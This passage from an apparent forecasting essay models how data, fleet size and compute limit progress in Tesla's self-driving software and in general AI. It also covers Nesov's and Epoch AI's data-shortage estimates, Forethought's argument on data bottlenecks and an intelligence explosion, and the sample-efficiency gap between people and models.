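| Latency, the minimum time each training step takes | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

The overall estimate was about 2 × 10^29 operations. The ranges for the limits overlap so much that the order in which they would be reached isn't certain. If the supply of data were at the bottom of its range, training would stop growing at 6 × 10^28 operations, and data would be the first limit unless power was also near its minimum. The data range is the widest, with its top more than 3,000 times its bottom, because the researchers were unsure about the quality of web text, the value of repeating it and the usefulness of images and video.

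The third step needs a correction where one input can replace another. Useful repeats of a text, for example, belong in the data supply.

Compute is easier to project than usable failures because companies announce large data centres years before they open, while there is no similar schedule for the faults that operating a fleet will reveal in 2028. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives build times of two to five years for its examples of data centres above one gigawatt, and about two years for a major upgrade to a chip factory.

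### A fleet that doubles every year

The earlier driving example started at 500 miles per intervention (M), with a fleet driving 10 million miles a day and each usable intervention raising M by a constant fraction c. Now suppose the fleet's mileage doubles every year, so that after t years it is F₀ × 2^t. Adding up the gains gives

M = M₀ + (cF₀ / ln 2) × (2^t − 1)

At the start, cF₀ is about 8,400 miles a year, so M = 500 + 12,100 × (2^t − 1). M reaches 50,000 after 2.3 years, when 2^t is about 5.1.

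The last column of the table shows what happens if a forecaster looks only at compute and assumes that training compute grows fourfold a year. M rises tenfold in the first 0.46 years, while compute nearly doubles, so the forecaster assumes that M will rise tenfold every time compute grows by that much.

| Miles per intervention | Fixed fleet | Fleet doubles yearly | Compute alone |
|---|---|---|---|
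| 5,000 | 0.5 years | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |
| 50,000 | 5.9 years | 2.3 years | 0.9 years |
| 500,000 | 59 years | 5.4 years | 1.4 years |

The three forecasts agree about the first milestone, so early success is no evidence for any of them.

Extrapolating from compute makes more sense while compute is the limit. Suppose the company can at first process only 2,000 interventions a day, a tenth of what its fleet produces, and this capacity grows fourfold a year with its compute. Processing is then the limit for the first eight months, until M reaches about 3,150. After that, the fleet produces fewer interventions than the company can process. M passes the three milestones after 0.8, 2.4 and 5.4 years. The initial shortage of capacity delays the first milestone by four months but the last by only about five days.

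The following table shows how the time to reach 500,000 miles per intervention depends on the assumptions. Processing capacity is unlimited again.

| Assumption changed | Slower case | Faster case |
|---|---|---|
| Each intervention teaches a third as much, or three times as much | 7.0 years | 3.9 years |
| Fleet mileage grows 1.5-fold or threefold a year | 7.9 years | 3.8 years |
| Value of each intervention halves or doubles with every tenfold gain | 8.0 years | 3.1 years |
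| The first two changes together | 10.6 years | 2.8 years |

A range of roughly 3 to 11 years reflects the uncertainty better than a single estimate of 5.4 years. The range could still be too pessimistic, because it assumes all progress comes from interventions. If better designs and simulation also doubled M every year, the central estimate would fall to 3.9 years.

A forecaster also needs to check the fleet's growth against what a company could sell. After 5.4 years, the fleet in the example would drive about 420 million miles a day, roughly ten times what Tesla's customers now drive with FSD.

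### The march of nines

The nines in Karpathy's "march of nines" are the digits in a reliability figure. A car that averages 500 miles per intervention completes 99.8 percent of its miles without one, and at 5,000 miles per intervention the figure is 99.98 percent. Each extra nine therefore means a tenfold gain in M, the miles per intervention.

His rule that every nine takes a constant amount of work fits the growth equation if work means usable interventions, since each nine takes a million of them. The time per nine still varies. In the growing-fleet example, the first nine takes 0.5 years, the second 1.9 and the third 3.1. Later nines take about 3.3 years each, because a fleet that doubles yearly takes that long to grow tenfold. With a fixed fleet, each nine takes ten times as long as the last.

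If work instead means engineers' time, a team of constant size would add nines at a steady pace. This can happen while the company has more useful failures than its engineers can handle. The same rule can therefore support a forecast of steady progress or a severe slowdown, depending on what is scarce.

### How Tesla's forecasts turned out

In October 2024, Tesla expected FSD to pass human level by the second quarter of 2025. The FSD Community Tracker's average for the version 12.5 builds was 183 miles per critical intervention. Reaching the 700,000-mile benchmark would have taken a 3,800-fold improvement in about eight months, or a doubling roughly every 20 days. By July 2025, the tracker's figure for the latest build was about 340 miles.

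That benchmark is too strict, because not every critical intervention prevents a crash. But the forecast also fails if the benchmark is the 30,000 city miles that Roth estimates for Waymo's cars when they began driving without safety drivers. Reaching that would have required a 164-fold improvement, and the tracker's figure hadn't doubled. Tesla could still claim success by counting collisions that happen while a human is supervising, so forecasters have to name their measure in advance.

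Musk's January 2026 figure of roughly 10 billion miles for safe unsupervised driving is harder to score, because he gave an amount of data rather than a date, and enough data doesn't guarantee the software is ready. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, noted that Tesla's customers had recently passed that total. Later readings of Tesla's mileage counter suggest this happened around May 2026. By late November the total was 18 billion, and customers still had to watch the road. Tesla's robotaxis were carrying passengers without a supervisor in several cities, but in October Elluswamy still said the main barriers to expansion were technological.

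The growth equation shows why total miles are a poor milestone. In the example, 10 billion miles raise M by about 23,000. At the rate of improvement implied by the tracker and Tesla's mileage, they raise it by only 1,100 to 1,800. Whether 10 billion miles are enough may depend on the share of its interventions a company can learn from.

The same rough figures give an alternative forecast for FSD, starting from 1,950 miles per critical intervention in June 2026:

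| Assumption | Reaches 30,000 miles | Reaches 700,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| M keeps rising tenfold every 21 months, as it has since summer 2024 | Mid-2028 | Early 2031 |
| All gains come from interventions, and mileage doubles yearly | Mid-2029 to early 2030 | 2034 |
| All gains come from interventions, and mileage stays at 40 million miles a day | 2037 to 2044 | After more than 250 years |

The last row is almost certainly too pessimistic, since Tesla's total FSD mileage has grown nearly threefold a year since May 2024. A date between those in the first two rows seems more likely, because Tesla also has larger models and better simulators. But the tracker has so little data that even this range is probably too narrow.

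### Text, funding and the growth of general AI

General AI has no direct equivalent of miles per intervention. The closest is probably the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale. Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 125.8, o1 at 142.3, GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, at 167. According to Epoch AI's trend data for September 2026, the best score had risen by about 14 points a year over the previous two years. Between GPT-5 and Astra, it rose by nearly 16 points a year.

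The index therefore shows no sign that a data shortage had slowed overall progress by late 2026. But it could miss a shortage in particular fields, because laboratories build training tasks for the kinds of skill that benchmarks measure.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on LessWrong, expects a slowdown later. In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), he estimated that the compute of the largest training systems was growing 3.55-fold a year, mostly because companies were spending more. At that pace a single system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought impossible without a transformative commercial success. Once spending stops rising, compute grows only as fast as chips become cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold growth he projected for 2022 to 2028 would then take another 22 years.

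One commenter modelled chip production instead of spending, and expected growth of 1.56-fold a year after the slowdown. That rate would shorten the 22 years to 17.

Nesov also expects text to run out at about the same time. Many large models are now mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. These models need less compute but more data. If a model uses one thirty-second of its parameters at a time, he estimates that it should train on about 240 tokens for each parameter it uses. By the 6ND rule, a run of 5 × 10^28 operations would then need

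D = √(240 × 5 × 10^28 / 6) ≈ 1.4 × 10^15 tokens

That is 1,400 trillion tokens, while the developers of two recent open models disclosed datasets of 36 trillion and 40 trillion. Nesov suggests a developer might manage with 100 trillion tokens repeated 14 times, but probably not very well.

Those 14 passes would be worth about 970 trillion fresh tokens under the repetition formula from Muennighoff and colleagues. The shortfall would raise the data penalty in the refitted Chinchilla formula by about 14 percent, which would slow progress but not stop it. The actual penalty could be considerably higher, because both formulas come from much smaller models and the repetition formula overestimates the value of heavy repetition.

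Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, agrees that developers could use all public human text before 2030. It estimates that the stock is 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens and that training datasets grow 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, a dataset of 40 trillion tokens would reach the bottom of the range in about a year and the top in just over three.

Epoch AI disagrees with Nesov about what happens next. It considers the shortage surmountable because images, video and audio could increase the data supply tenfold or more, and because models can generate more training data. During its reasoning training, DeepSeek-R1 generated trillions of tokens from tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems. In early 2024, OpenAI's models produced about 100 billion tokens a day, or 37 trillion a year. At that rate they would take 38 years to produce the 1,400 trillion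 in Nesov's example, but their output has probably grown a lot since then.

Generated text helps only if it teaches the model something new, and video only if it improves the skills being forecast. Epoch AI acknowledges that both are uncertain. Generating and checking text also takes compute, so solving the data shortage this way would make a compute shortage more likely.

The index fits both forecasts so far, because Nesov didn't expect a slowdown before about 2028. If the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, a later slowdown in compute growth from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year would cut the index's rise from about 15 points a year to 4. The change might appear only in the early 2030s, since developers need time to make full use of new compute. Faster algorithmic progress could hide it.

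### Would data shortages prevent an intelligence explosion?

Some forecasters expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software at an accelerating rate, even without many more chips. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) considers whether a lack of data would stop this. It concludes that data shortages might significantly delay the automation of AI research, but would probably make the explosion itself less than twice as long.

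The first shortage is of training material about new techniques. Today's models learned current AI research methods from millions of posts, lessons and programs written by people. If an AI system invents a new method, no such material will exist for it, so the next system will understand the method less well. Developers could have AI systems write the missing explanations and examples, extra work that Forethought calls a "paradigm tax".

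Data quality is the second problem. Developers can improve a weak model by paying experts to demonstrate their work, but once the model surpasses the experts, it has to produce better examples itself. Forethought expects that it can, partly because checking a solution is often easier than finding one.

Neither problem necessarily prevents acceleration. Suppose successive improvements would take 12, 8 and 5.3 months, each two-thirds as long as the one before. If data shortages make every improvement take 50 percent longer, the times become 18, 12 and 8 months, so progress is slower but still accelerates.

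This holds only if the delay lengthens each step by the same proportion. If the first step takes 1.5 times as long, the second 2.25 times and the third 3.4 times, all three take 18 months and the acceleration disappears. In driving with a fixed fleet, the delay grows even faster. AI research has an advantage because a laboratory can run experiments and study its systems' failures whenever it likes. But the delay could still grow with each step if judging a better research idea required ever larger or longer experiments.

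Forethought takes a compute shortage more seriously. Some new algorithms outperform older ones only in larger training runs, so algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing. This slowdown could plausibly prevent the intelligence explosion from accelerating, even with plenty of data.

After the explosion, Forethought expects AI to learn most work in competitive industries within about a year. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and surroundings for four months, they would supply about 300 years of experience. However, the recordings would show competent humans, and in DAgger's experiments, models trained on such demonstrations recovered poorly from their own mistakes. Forethought answers that AI would by then learn as efficiently as a person, so it would need only a few mistakes to learn from. Companies might also refuse to share their data, although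 Forethought expects high prices and exclusive contracts to persuade many of them.

The index is only a weak test of this argument. In some fields, training data is already close to the quality of the best human work, and Forethought notes that continued progress in those fields would suggest the effect is small. The overall index has risen steadily, which is consistent with a small effect. But it hasn't clearly accelerated over the past two years, so it isn't evidence that an explosion has begun.

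### Can better algorithms learn from less?

Forethought's forecast relies on future algorithms matching human sample efficiency, which means learning a skill from as little data as a person needs. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI is very far from this. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, while the largest models train on tens or hundreds of trillions. He describes the gap as close to a millionfold.

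Patel also compares how much data people and AI need to learn to drive. A teenager learns in about 20 hours, and Patel thinks Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience. Sixteen years of waking life is about 93,000 hours. Ten billion fleet miles at 30 miles per hour is 330 million hours, roughly 3,600 times as much, which is within his range. However, Waymo's scaling study used 447,000 hours, less than five times the teenager's total. Its models received ready-made descriptions of each scene and weren't complete drivers, but the gap depends on whether the comparison uses all the miles a fleet drives or only those used for training.

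One possible explanation is that the brain is much larger than today's models. Patel replies that larger models can't close the gap. At the compute-optimal point, the size penalty in the Chinchilla formula is b/a times the data penalty. An infinitely large model would have no size penalty, so it could reach the same loss with less data by a factor of

(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

The factor is about 7 with the refitted constants, and Patel gives about 10. A commenter in *Scaling hypothesis 2*, another LessWrong discussion, makes the same argument and puts the gap at a thousandfold to a millionfold.

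The calculation applies to loss on ordinary text, though. A reader of Dwarkesh Patel's essay pointed out that a small improvement in loss might let a model learn a new task much faster. Another reader doubted that loss is a fair measure, since people would do worse than language models at predicting the next token.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* attributes most of the gap between people and neural networks to unfair comparisons. People bring years of experience to a new task, while researchers often test networks that start with none. The essay describes an experiment in which human players finished a video game in under 2 minutes, but took more than 20 after researchers disguised its familiar objects.

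The essay argues that known methods could close most of the remaining gap. EfficientZero V2, which plans inside a learned model of its environment, beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after two hours of play, but failed badly on several that require long exploration. For text, a method that generates new documents from pairs of related ones recovered up to about 60 percent of the gain from having 20 times more unique data. Such methods generally use more compute for each real example, so they would turn part of a data shortage into a compute shortage.

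In the comments, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that no existing general algorithm can learn to drive from the mix of experience and brief practice that a human gets, and that a lack of computing power isn't the reason. The essay's author agreed that some algorithmic ideas are missing, but gave a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a human from about two years of varied driving. Such a model would need over 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current in-car computer. Nobody has run the experiment, and the Epoch index can't settle the dispute because developers have increased data and compute at the same time.

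A forecaster can include the dispute as a separate scenario. In the growing-fleet example, an algorithm that learned 100 times as much from each intervention would cut the time to reach 500,000 miles from 5.4 years to six months. If the chance of such a breakthrough were 10 percent a year, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of one within 5.4 years would be about 43 percent. Even a modest annual chance can make early dates much more likely than one would expect from the central estimate.

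### Common errors

A forecaster who treats the current limit as permanent will usually get the later dates wrong. Within seven months, Musk went from saying that training compute limited FSD to saying that validation did. A forecast of FSD's progress based only on Tesla's chip purchases would soon have needed revision. A forecast should therefore state what would show that the limit had moved, such as a larger training run that brought little improvement on the same data.

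It is also a mistake to apply driving's limit to software, because a laboratory can make more attempts at checkable tasks by buying compute instead of expanding a fleet. If attempts grew fourfold a year and the other assumptions of the driving example held, each later tenfold gain would take about 1.7 years, compared with 3.3 years for a fleet that doubles yearly. Compute can replace a fleet in this way only where a program can check the results quickly and the laboratory has enough varied tasks.

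Counting raw data as useful data can make a shortage look much further away than it is. Nesov cites an estimate that the web archive Common Crawl had collected 240 trillion tokens of unfiltered pages before 2023, about six times the size of the largest disclosed dataset he mentions. Even filtered text may be redundant. One reader of his post suggested that descriptions of 10,000 churches might teach a model little more about the purpose of buildings than the first few did. A forecaster should test a sample of the extra data and count only the part that improves the model.
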